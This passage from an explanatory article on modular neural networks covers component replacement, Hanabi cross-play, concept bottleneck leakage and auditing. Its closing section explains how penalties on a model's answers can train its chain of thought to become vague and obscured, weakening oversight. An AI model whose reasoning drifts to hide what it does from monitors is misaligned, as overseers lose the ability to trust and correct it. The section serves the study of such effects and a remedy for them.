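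A soft prompt is easy to remove but hard to interpret. In one study, a single soft prompt for maths closed 86.8 per cent of the gap between the frozen model's predictions and the expert's, apparently by making the model question its intermediate results. Written instructions to question those results closed at most 2.1 per cent of the gap.

### What keeps the components compatible

All four methods start every component from the same model, but that is not enough unless something stays fixed while the components learn. Morrison and colleagues also tried averaging complete models that had started out identical and then been mid-trained on different subjects. The averaged model scored 6.5 and could hardly do anything, because the models had diverged too far.

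The two-number network shows why. With $a=2$ and $b=3$, training for a new target of $8x$ changed both numbers, and the new $a$ no longer fitted the old $b$. If everyone agrees to keep $a$ at 2, one team can train $b=4$ for a target of $8x$ and another $b=5$ for $10x$, and both results fit the same first component. Agreeing on the interface beforehand lets the teams work independently. They must all train against the same numbers at the interface, but they don't need to know what those numbers mean, as they would with one of Parnas's written specifications.

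The drawback of agreeing on a frozen interface is that the interface can't improve. BAR relaxes the agreement by letting attention change and averaging the versions later, which allows new behaviour but makes the components less independent.

The experts also share the router. In the earlier example, the maths and general experts scored 2 and 1. If a code expert that scores 1.5 is added and only two places are available, it displaces the general expert, and the maths expert's share falls from 0.73 to 0.62. The layer's output changes even though the old experts have not. This may be why BAR lost points on competition problems, though the researchers did not trace the cause. Soft prompts avoid the router, but they compete for the model's attention.

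| Method | What changes after the components are joined | Data needed for that |
|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | The whole model, or everything except the experts | All of it |
| FlexOlmo | Nothing, or only the router | None, or public text |
| BAR | Shared parts, by averaging, and the router | 5% of the finetuning examples from every subject |
| Soft prompts | Nothing | None |

The router also limits how many experts a model can usefully hold. FlexOlmo with eight experts did as well with four active as with more. These studies show no collapse as experts are added, but none tested more than eight. BAR scored 48.2 with four of its five experts active but only 36.8 with three, and its maths score dropped from 55.1 to 19.5. The maths expert had scored 55.8 with only the frozen original beside it, so the router evidently failed to select it. If almost every expert has to run for every token,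 each new one makes the model slower. Soft prompts slow the model less, since each adds only 256 positions to the input.

Of all the changes, improving the shared model itself takes the most work. Morrison and colleagues say that upgrading the original assistant currently means retraining every expert, and Zhang and colleagues would have to remake all their prompts for a new model.

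## What happens when one component is replaced and the rest stay?

When Morrison and colleagues upgraded their maths expert, the combined model improved at maths and changed little elsewhere. Other systems get worse when one of their components gets better. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement. The paper considers systems in which each component learns separately and passes its results to the next, as when a company buys one component from a cloud provider and builds the next one itself.

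Let $v$ be an upstream component and $w$ a downstream one that uses its output. A developer replaces $v$ with $v'$, then retrains $w$ on the new output to get $w'$. If $\ell$ is a component's error on a fixed test, the improvement is self-defeating when

$$\ell_v(v') < \ell_v(v) \quad\text{but}\quad \ell_w(w') > \ell_w(w).$$

A self-defeating improvement does harm even after the downstream component has adapted to it. The failed LunarLander swap is not an example, because the controller had no chance to adapt to its new encoder.

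### Where the extra error comes from

Wu and colleagues compare the downstream component with the best possible one and split the difference into three parts:

$$\ell_w(w\circ v)-\ell_w(w^*)=\underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger\!\circ v)-\ell_w(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}}+\underbrace{\ell_w(w^\dagger_{H}\!\circ v)-\ell_w(w^\dagger\!\circ v)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\ell_w(w\circ v)-\ell_w(w^\dagger_{H}\!\circ v)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

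Here $w\circ v$ means that $w$ takes the output of $v$ as input. The best possible solution to the downstream task is $w^*$, and the best possible use of $v$'s output is $w^\dagger$. The best use that this kind of downstream component could learn is $w^\dagger_H$, and $w$ is what training finds. A better $v$ can increase any of the three parts.

Upstream error rises when the new output lacks something the downstream task needs. Suppose a recogniser should output 1 for dogs and 0 for cats. The old version gives terriers 0.7 and poodles 0.9, and the new one gives both exactly 1. The new version recognises dogs more accurately, but a downstream component that uses its output to name the breed can no longer tell terriers from poodles.

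Replacing a component with a more accurate one raises approximation error when the downstream component is too simple to use the better output. Suppose a robot can grip parcels between 20 and 40 cm long. Its old perception component measures 10 cm and 30 cm parcels correctly but reports 60 cm parcels as 10 cm. The grip component can learn only one cut-off, so it grips everything measured above 20 cm and is always right. A new perception component measures all three sizes correctly. The grip component now needs a second cut-off to reject the 60 cm parcels, but it cannot learn one even if it is retrained.

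Estimation error rises when the downstream component could use the better output but has too little data to learn how. For example, the grip component may be able to learn two cut-offs, but if none of its few training examples shows a long parcel, it will still try to grip 60 cm parcels.

A system with two upstream components also has a compatibility error, which Wu and colleagues treat as part of the upstream error. Suppose one detector mistakes posters for people and another mistakes coat stands for people. A planner that stops the robot only when both detectors report a person makes no mistakes. An update then stops the first detector from mistaking posters for people but makes it mistake coat stands for people. If coat stands are rarer than posters, the first detector is now more accurate. But both detectors now mistake coat stands for people, and retraining the planner can't help because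 nothing in its input distinguishes a coat stand from a person.

### Better distance estimates, worse detection

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. Its upstream component estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right images. Dividing a constant by the disparity gives the distance, so nearby objects have large disparities. The old version was trained to minimise errors in distance, and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. This change reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21.

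The researchers retrained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The scores below are average precision for three-dimensional boxes, where higher is better:

| Detector | Training examples | Old disparity component | New disparity component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | All distances | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | All distances | 33.64 | 32.78 |
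| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | All distances | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | All distances | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | Within 20 metres | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | Within 20 metres | 44.10 | 46.14 |

When the researchers scored positions on a map instead of three-dimensional boxes, all four detectors trained on all distances did worse with the new component.

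The new component was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate further away. Most cars in the data were far away, so the car detectors received worse information about most of the cars, which is an upstream error. Whether the new component counts as an improvement also depends on the test. A test that measured errors in metres might well have favoured the old component.

The pedestrian result needs a different explanation, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new component was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy data on distant pedestrians had made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the new component helped both detectors. For Point-RCNN, however, this only restored the original performance, with a best score of 34.20 compared with 34.42 for the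 old component.

### Testing a repair before building it

A developer can estimate how much a better component would improve a system by having people correct the current component's output. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) did this with an image-captioning system. A detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without access to the picture, and a reranker chooses the caption that fits best. Paid workers corrected the output of one component for 1,000 pictures, and the later components ran on the corrected output without retraining.

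Other workers found 57.8 per cent of the original captions satisfactory. Correcting the detector raised this to 68.0 per cent, correcting the language model to 59.3 per cent and correcting the reranker to 73.6 per cent. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9 per cent. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because it gave a low probability to a bear in glasses. Correcting only the words for activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1 per cent. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which could not always form a sensible sentence from the right verbs.

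This kind of test requires an interface that people can read, such as a list of words from which workers can remove "computer". They couldn't correct the unlabelled numbers that pass between an encoder and a controller.

### Replacing a partner

In a team of agents, each agent is a component, and its actions are part of the interface. Developers often train such teams by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. To test whether a partner can be replaced, researchers use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

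A common test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order onto five coloured stacks, and can use a turn to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Agents that train together can give these hints private meanings. For example, one agent might hint "blue" to make its partner play the leftmost card (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023).

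The shared reward strengthens such a convention because both players learn it together. But the rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike, so in another training run "red" could come to mean the same thing. The choice of colour is as arbitrary as the scale of the number passed between the components of the two-number network.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine, which scores 1 point in training but only about 0.11 on average with a partner from another training run. The tenth lever is the better choice with an unfamiliar partner because it is the only one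 that differs from the others.

Their method, Other-Play, trains an agent to work with partners that use different labels. If $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies and $J$ is their expected return, Other-Play looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. During training, each player sees the colours in its own random order, so a rule that gives only blue a special meaning usually fails.

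Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using several network designs and random seeds. They started with SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi, and added Other-Play, an extra task of predicting whether the agent could play or discard each card, or both:

| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
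| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer could find the problem only by swapping partners. In one mismatched SAD pair, one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play still allowed some private conventions. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works however the colours are ordered.

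The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They scored an average of 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) supports more tests of this kind by providing simulated partners based on more than 100,000 human games.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested agents that use no conventions in three-player Hanabi, and found that they did worse than Other-Play agents with familiar partners but better with strangers. They scored 20.52 with familiar partners (self-play) and 20.41 with strangers (cross-play), while Other-Play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36.

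### Cross-play since then

Ordinary training may produce more compatible agents than these early results suggest. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that cross-play in cooperative tasks with hidden information can improve greatly if training strongly rewards random variation in an agent's choices and the finished agent then always takes its most probable action. The paper recommends measuring cross-play as well as self-play when choosing training settings.

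Agents from different companies would differ in more than their random seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied the code behind Other-Play, including the network design and the learning-rate schedule, and tested the resulting agents in Yokai, another cooperative game. Of 22 versions, 11 played well enough in self-play to include. Agents from those 11 scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so these details made no measurable difference. However, one team wrote all the versions and tested only one game and one method.

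Language models that have never interacted already share a language, but they can still interpret a signal differently. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light, which loses no points, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, which loses 5. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Without an agreed code, guessing from the light earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5.

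Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each model's written reasoning presented its own choice as the usual or natural one.

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was the same model didn't help either. It removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and instead turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information. Newer models are not reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

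Giving every agent a short text of general principles for coordination in advance did help. The agents then consistently chose the safe 5 points. The text did not say what the light meant, so it could also apply to other games. Like Other-Play, this approach requires developers to agree on a method beforehand, but not on a code for each task.

### Describing an input by its similarity to shared examples

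An encoder and a controller can't settle the meaning of their interface with written principles, because they exchange unlabelled numbers. Relative representations instead describe each input by how similar it is to a set of reference inputs, called anchors. If $E$ is the encoder and $a_1,\dots,a_K$ are the anchors, the controller receives

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(E(x),E(a_1)),\dots,\cos(E(x),E(a_K))\big).$$

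The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose one encoder turns a camera frame into $(3,4)$ and two anchors into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The frame's cosines with the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. A second encoder produces the same lists rotated by 90 degrees and doubled, so the frame becomes $(-8,6)$ and the anchors become $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$. The cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8, so a controller trained on the first encoder's cosines can also use the second's.

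This removes only some of the differences between encoders. If the second encoder doubles just the first number in each list, the frame becomes $(6,4)$ and the anchors become $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which changes the cosines to about 0.83 and 0.55. Zhao and colleagues showed that networks can stretch their internal numbers in this way as well as rotate them.

Interchangeable components save developers from training an agent for every combination of conditions. Suppose a driving game has four background colours and three tasks. Covering all 12 combinations with ordinary agents takes 12 training runs. With interchangeable components, four runs could be enough if they include every colour and every task. The developer also needs matching anchors, which are pictures of the same moment against each background.

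Ricciardi and colleagues found in *R3L* that relative representations did not make training unstable in CarRacing. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that driving controllers lost little or no performance when they received an encoder for another background. An ordinary agent trained on several colours could drive on all of them, but its components always failed when combined with components from other runs.

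Agents have to use relative representations from the start of training, and this does not always work. In a later comparison, Ricciardi and colleagues could not train such agents at all for one set of tests. They proposed a linear translation instead, which can be applied to agents that are already trained. It reduces performance slightly in CarRacing but substantially in LunarLander.

### Replacing parts gradually

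If the rest of the network can keep learning, developers can replace a component with one of a different kind. In *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) convert a network one part at a time. Each new part learns to produce internal numbers similar to those of the part it replaces. The new parts already in place keep learning too, while the remaining old parts stay frozen. Once every part is new, the network trains end to end on the original task.

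The researchers compared this progressive method with matching each part independently and with training the new network without any matching. All three methods had the same total number of training steps. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet:

| Original and replacement | Original | No matching | Independent matching | Progressive matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, with simple linear layers instead of image filters | 69.7% | 40.0% | 45.1% | 62.1% |
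| DINOv2, with no attention between parts of the image | 81.0% | 68.7% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-50, with the smaller ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 68.9% | 61.5% | 73.8% |

Independent matching did worse than no matching in two of the three cases. Each new part had been trained on input from the original network, but in the assembled network its input came from other new parts, whose small errors were absent from its training. Progressive matching reduces this problem by letting the new parts adjust to one another, but separate teams can then no longer build them independently.

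The new parts may depend less on the old ones' training than the name suggests. When the researchers used a ResNet-18 with random, untrained parameters as the original, the converted network still reached 60.9 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the original's design rather than its training. The final stage of training can also change every parameter, so an audit of a part done before that stage may no longer apply.

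A new part with random parameters can disrupt even a well-trained network, because the layers after it suddenly receive unfamiliar input. Bradbury, Kasanagottu and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Continuous Replacement*, avoid a sudden change by mixing the output $T$ of the old part with the output $S$ of the new one:

$$\alpha\,T+(1-\alpha)\,S.$$

They lower $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. In a small image classifier, this restored accuracy sooner than choosing randomly between the two parts at each step, but final accuracy was similar, at about 78 to 80 per cent. The experiment used a single random seed. The paper describes the surrounding network as frozen, but its appendix describes training with no layers frozen, so the other layers may have helped restore accuracy.

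Copying parts between closely related models may work without further training. In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) copied selected layers between Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, two versions of a small language model. In one test, copying 64 sets of weights from the better model raised the other's accuracy in mathematics from 16 to 26 per cent, while the better model scored 30 per cent. The test had only 50 problems, so the gain was five correct answers. The researchers tried five different numbers of copied sets and reported the best result.

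### Which interfaces allow replacement?

Giving the interface a defined meaning helps, but the detection experiment shows that it isn't enough. Distance means the same thing to every component, yet more accurate disparity estimates made the detectors worse. The specification lacked limits on how large the errors may be, and where. A developer could require a distance component to be accurate to within 5 per cent up to 20 metres and 10 per cent beyond that, then check each replacement separately in both ranges. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest constraining a component's outputs more tightly, for example by adjusting its stated probabilities to match how often it is right.

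When nobody can define the meaning of what components pass to each other, the components need something else in common, such as a frozen core, a set of anchors or a training method that discourages private codes. Replacing a component then requires little or no further training, but the shared part restricts what the components can learn. The convention-free Hanabi agents lost 3.5 points in self-play because of this restriction.

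Retraining the neighbouring components makes many more replacements possible, including changes of architecture. The amount of retraining then grows with the number of components that depend on the new one, which Wu and colleagues say can reach hundreds or even thousands in a large system. The developer also has to test the downstream components again after retraining, because a better score for the new component does not guarantee a better score for any of them.

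## Can components be audited one at a time?

People can audit a component, or correct its output by hand, only if they can read its interface. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built image classifiers with such an interface and trained them in several ways, so their results show how separate training affects auditing.

### An interface made of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has two components. The first takes an image and predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs. The second takes only these predictions as input and predicts the answer, such as the severity of arthritis.

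Koh and colleagues used two tasks. In one, the model graded knee x-rays on a four-level scale using ten concepts. In the other, it identified 200 species of birds using 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wings are black. Let $g$ be the concept component and $f$ the answer component, and let $x$ be an image with true concepts $c$ and correct answer $y$. The researchers compared three ways of training the pair:

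- **Independent:** $g$ learns to predict $c$ from $x$, and $f$ learns to predict $y$ from the true concepts. The two components work together only after training.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, in the same way. Then $f$ learns from $g$'s predictions, including the wrong ones.
- **Joint:** both learn together by reducing

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C}\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big).$$

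The first term is the loss on the answer, the second is the loss on the concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary end-to-end training.

| Training | Birds: share of species wrong | Knee x-rays: error in the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary, no concepts | 0.175 | 0.441 |

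The x-ray figures are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3. On birds, independent training did 6.5 percentage points worse than ordinary training, and joint training made up most of that difference. On x-rays, training the components separately did not increase the error. Radiologists use these concepts when they grade a knee, which may be why the second component needed little information beyond them. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the x-rays did roughly as well as an ordinary model trained on all of them.

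Named concepts also reduced errors when the backgrounds of the pictures changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary model got the species wrong 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for the independent model. A concept such as wing colour applies to many species, so in training it had appeared against many backgrounds and was less tied to any one of them.

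An auditor might try to avoid this labelling by reading the concepts out of an ordinary network after training. In the same study, linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a concept from the network's internal numbers, were wrong about bird concepts 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for the independent model. A probe also shows only that the information is present. The auditor can't use it to change one concept and see whether the answer depends on it.

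### Correcting concepts by hand

A concept bottleneck does allow that test. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can change that one entry and let the second component recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels.

On x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, the error also fell substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of related concepts. Because the researchers chose those groups in random order, many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified. They also assumed that the expert never makes a mistake.

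Independent training worked best when the expert corrected every concept, although without corrections it was slightly worse than the other two schemes on x-rays. It did best with corrections because $f$ had learned from true concepts, which is what the corrections supply. In the other schemes $f$ had adapted to $g$'s predictions, so the true concepts were slightly unfamiliar input.

In one joint model, corrections made the grades slightly worse. The researchers had trained it with $\lambda = 0.01$, which put little weight on the concepts, so the numbers at the interface no longer matched their labels well.

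When Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer network that predicts the grade with a single linear layer, concept and grade accuracy stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. They do not know why. They conclude that concept accuracy and task accuracy are not enough to determine how well corrections will work. An auditor who measured only those two accuracies would have missed this difference between the models.

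### How a concept score carries extra information

Leakage is information that crosses an interface beyond what the interface is said to carry. In concept bottleneck models, soft scores usually carry this extra information. The first component passes on a number such as 0.73, which is supposed to be the probability that a concept is present, instead of a "yes" or "no".

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an example with points on a plane. The points form four clusters at different heights. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper half, and the correct answers alternate from one cluster to the next. If the concept component simply turns height $h$ into a score with the usual formula $1/(1+e^{-h})$, the interface carries these numbers:

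| Height of cluster | Upper half? | Concept score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | No | 0.12 | A |
| −1 | No | 0.27 | B |
| 1 | Yes | 0.73 | A |
| 2 | Yes | 0.88 | B |

The concept is useless for finding the answer, because both "yes" and "no" occur with A and with B, but the scores identify the answer exactly. In an experiment with clusters of this kind, Lockhart and colleagues found that a classifier was right 85.6 per cent of the time when it received the scores. When Lockhart and colleagues rounded the scores to yes or no, its accuracy fell to 49.5 per cent, no better than guessing.

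This happened under sequential training, in which the concept component learned first, from concept labels alone, and received no corrections based on the answer. It still leaked information because smooth scores preserve part of the input's structure, which a component trained on them can use. Separate training signals therefore do not guarantee a narrow interface. Independent training gives the answer component less opportunity to exploit leaked information, because it learns from the true yes-or-no concept labels rather than the scores.

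Lockhart and colleagues also describe a test in which Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) used a concept component that could recognise only the handwritten digits 3 and 4. They removed every 3 and 4 from the data and had the model classify the remaining digits as odd or even. The correct concept report for every picture was "neither", yet the model classified about 69 per cent of them correctly.

Joint training can make leakage worse. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) explain in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the loss on the answer can then reshape the concept scores. In the table above, joint training could change 0.12 to 0.02 and 0.27 to 0.45. Both would still round to "no", but clusters A and B would be easier to tell apart, and the scores would no longer be usable as probabilities.

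Passing on only "yes" or "no" reduces leakage, but sources disagree about whether it prevents leakage completely. Lockhart and colleagues say that it does, while *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less. Mistakes could be one cause. If a warehouse robot's perception component wrongly marks every parcel from one supplier as damaged, the next component can learn to recognise that supplier from the pattern of errors.

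Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about a concept. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' tests, that uncertainty helped predict the answer, and rounding reduced accuracy to 51.9 per cent. They restored it to 95.2 per cent by running the concept component many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result and averaging the rounded results. On the clusters with alternating answers, accuracy with the same method stayed at chance, as it should.

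### Measuring leakage and finding where it matters

To put a number on leakage, Makonnen and colleagues ask how much the predicted concepts $\hat{c}$ reveal about the answer to someone who already has the true concepts:

$$I(y;\hat{c}\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat{c},c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example with four equal-sized clusters, the true concept leaves two equally likely answers, or one bit of uncertainty. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

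For real data, an auditor has to estimate both quantities by training two classifiers, one that receives only the true concepts and one that receives both the true and the predicted concepts. Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell as they should, but they depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, which true leakage can't be.

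Even a good estimate is only one number for the whole model. Ragkousis and Parbhoo try to find the cases that depend on leakage. They first train a decision tree that uses yes-or-no questions about the true concepts. Where a branch ends in a group of examples that the concepts cannot separate further, they try to split the group with questions about the soft scores, keeping the same minimum group size. If the split works, the model has information about that group that the concepts lack. The auditor can see from the new questions which scores carry this information, and the rest of the tree stays free of leakage.

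### Does a concept bottleneck restrict anything?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information, so a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

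Experiments tested whether features left out of the concept list could still be predicted from the model's internal numbers. One dataset consists of computer-drawn rooms, each containing an object. The model had to name the object's shape, and the only concepts were the object's colour and size, which are poor clues to its shape. A concept bottleneck model nevertheless got every shape right. Its concept representations also removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which was irrelevant to the task.

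Almudévar and colleagues propose a third loss that pulls each score towards a fixed value, $+3$ if the concept is present and $-3$ if it is absent. In the four-cluster example, the two lower clusters would both move towards $-3$, so the difference between them would disappear. The table gives accuracy with the strictest setting of this loss. In every dataset, the concept list was deliberately incomplete.

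| Task | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | With the third loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a drawn object | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animal classes | 91.6% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The fall from 100 to 30.1 per cent on shapes indicates that nearly all of the bottleneck model's success there came from information its concepts were not supposed to carry. For this reason, and because accuracy on the concepts hardly changed, Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lost accuracy as a fault.

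The case is weaker for photographs. On birds, the concept scores removed 3.8 per cent of the uncertainty about hidden features, the same as in an ordinary network, so the bottleneck had not reduced leakage, though there was little to reduce. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 18.5 per cent, and even the strictest setting lowered it only to 17.6. The third loss made corrections more reliable in some cases. In ordinary concept bottleneck models, correcting many concepts sometimes raised the error, which the researchers attribute to the leaked information. On animals, where every model leaked little, all the methods responded to corrections about equally well.

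### A defence of leakage

Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists make a model without leakage too inaccurate to be useful. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A hybrid model, which passed on the same 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers, identified 73.3 per cent. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

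The usual objection is that a model with so much extra information will ignore its concepts, and some leaky models did barely respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this by adding a loss that measures the error on the answer when all the concepts have been corrected:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

The expression $g(x\mid C:=c)$ is the first component's output after someone replaces its concepts with the true ones. With a strong weight on this loss, the hybrid model responded well to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five inputs that the answer component weighted most heavily. On average, 4.3 of the five matched those in the independent model, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in random seed. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 matched.

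Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the extra information stays in its own part of the interface and a correction changes only the part that belongs to the concept. This definition suits a radiologist who wants to correct a grade, but it is less helpful to an auditor who has to rule out an influence on the grade. Suppose a hospital wants assurance that the grade does not depend on which x-ray machine took the picture. If the second component receives only ten true concepts, the auditor can check them for signs of the machine. If it also receives 500 unlabelled numbers, the machine could affect the grade through those numbers even if every concept is correct and every correction works.

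In reply to such concerns, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But that model's answers, though often wrong, depend only on the listed concepts. The paper also leaves aside the risk that leaked information contains misleading shortcuts, on the ground that all neural networks share this risk.

### Components that do not perform their named jobs

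Unlike concept bottleneck models, which have labels for every concept, the neural module networks that Subramanian and colleagues studied learned mainly from the final answer. Their components often did not do their named jobs. The researchers measured this with a score that combines the share of human-marked objects that a component found with the share of its choices that were right. The highest possible score was 0.89 rather than 1, because the system could choose only from boxes that another program had drawn.

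| Network | Accuracy of the final answer | Match with the named jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible "count" component, trained on answers only | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" restricted to adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted "count", separated words and some training on intermediate outputs | 68.7% | 0.47 |

In the most accurate of these networks, the components did their named jobs least faithfully. For one picture, its "find" component gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet its "count" component still produced the correct number, three.

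Leakage contributed here too. The component meant to select llamas received a numerical representation of the word "llamas", but the language model had computed it from the whole sentence, which also mentioned eating. The component selected no llamas, presumably because it was selecting only llamas that were eating and the picture showed none. When the researchers removed the rest of the sentence from its input, it selected the right boxes. "Separated words" in the third row of the table refers to this change.

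Even the best network reached only about half the possible score, and scores varied widely around the average. The "find" component scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in the data, and 0.05 for safety pins. An audit that used only common objects would have greatly overstated how well the component works.

Testing a network on new kinds of questions does not reliably show whether its components are faithful, meaning that they do their named jobs, because the link between faithfulness and generalisation evidently depends on the task. Subramanian and colleagues found that, with pictures, the least faithful network tended to generalise best. With text, they trained a network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums. Training some components on their intermediate outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

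### Reasoning and answer as two components

A language model that reasons before it answers can be treated as two components, one that writes the reasoning and one that uses that text to write the answer. The reasoning is useful to an auditor only if training on the answer does not change it for unrelated reasons. A developer might try to ensure this by scoring only the answer. Drori and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that penalties on the answer alter the reasoning anyway, an effect they call feedback spillover.

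Suppose a model receives a question $q$, writes reasoning $r$ and gives an answer $a$. It earns a reward $R$ for solving the task and loses a penalty $P$ if the answer contains something the developer doesn't want. If $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each piece of text, the basic policy-gradient rule changes the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(R-P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(r\mid q)\;+\;(R-P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid q,r).$$

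The first term changes how likely the model is to write that reasoning, and the second changes how likely it is to give that answer. In the formula, the penalty can affect the reasoning in two ways.

One route is the penalty in the first term. Suppose the developer penalises a certain word in the answer, and the word appears in 80 per cent of answers after detailed reasoning but 20 per cent after vague reasoning. With a task reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, detailed reasoning earns 0.2 on average and vague reasoning earns 0.8. Training then favours vague reasoning, although no one has scored the reasoning. The remedy, which Drori and colleagues call reward targeting, is to leave the penalty out of the first term and train the reasoning on $R$ alone. Both kinds of reasoning in the example then earn 1, so the penalty no longer favours either.

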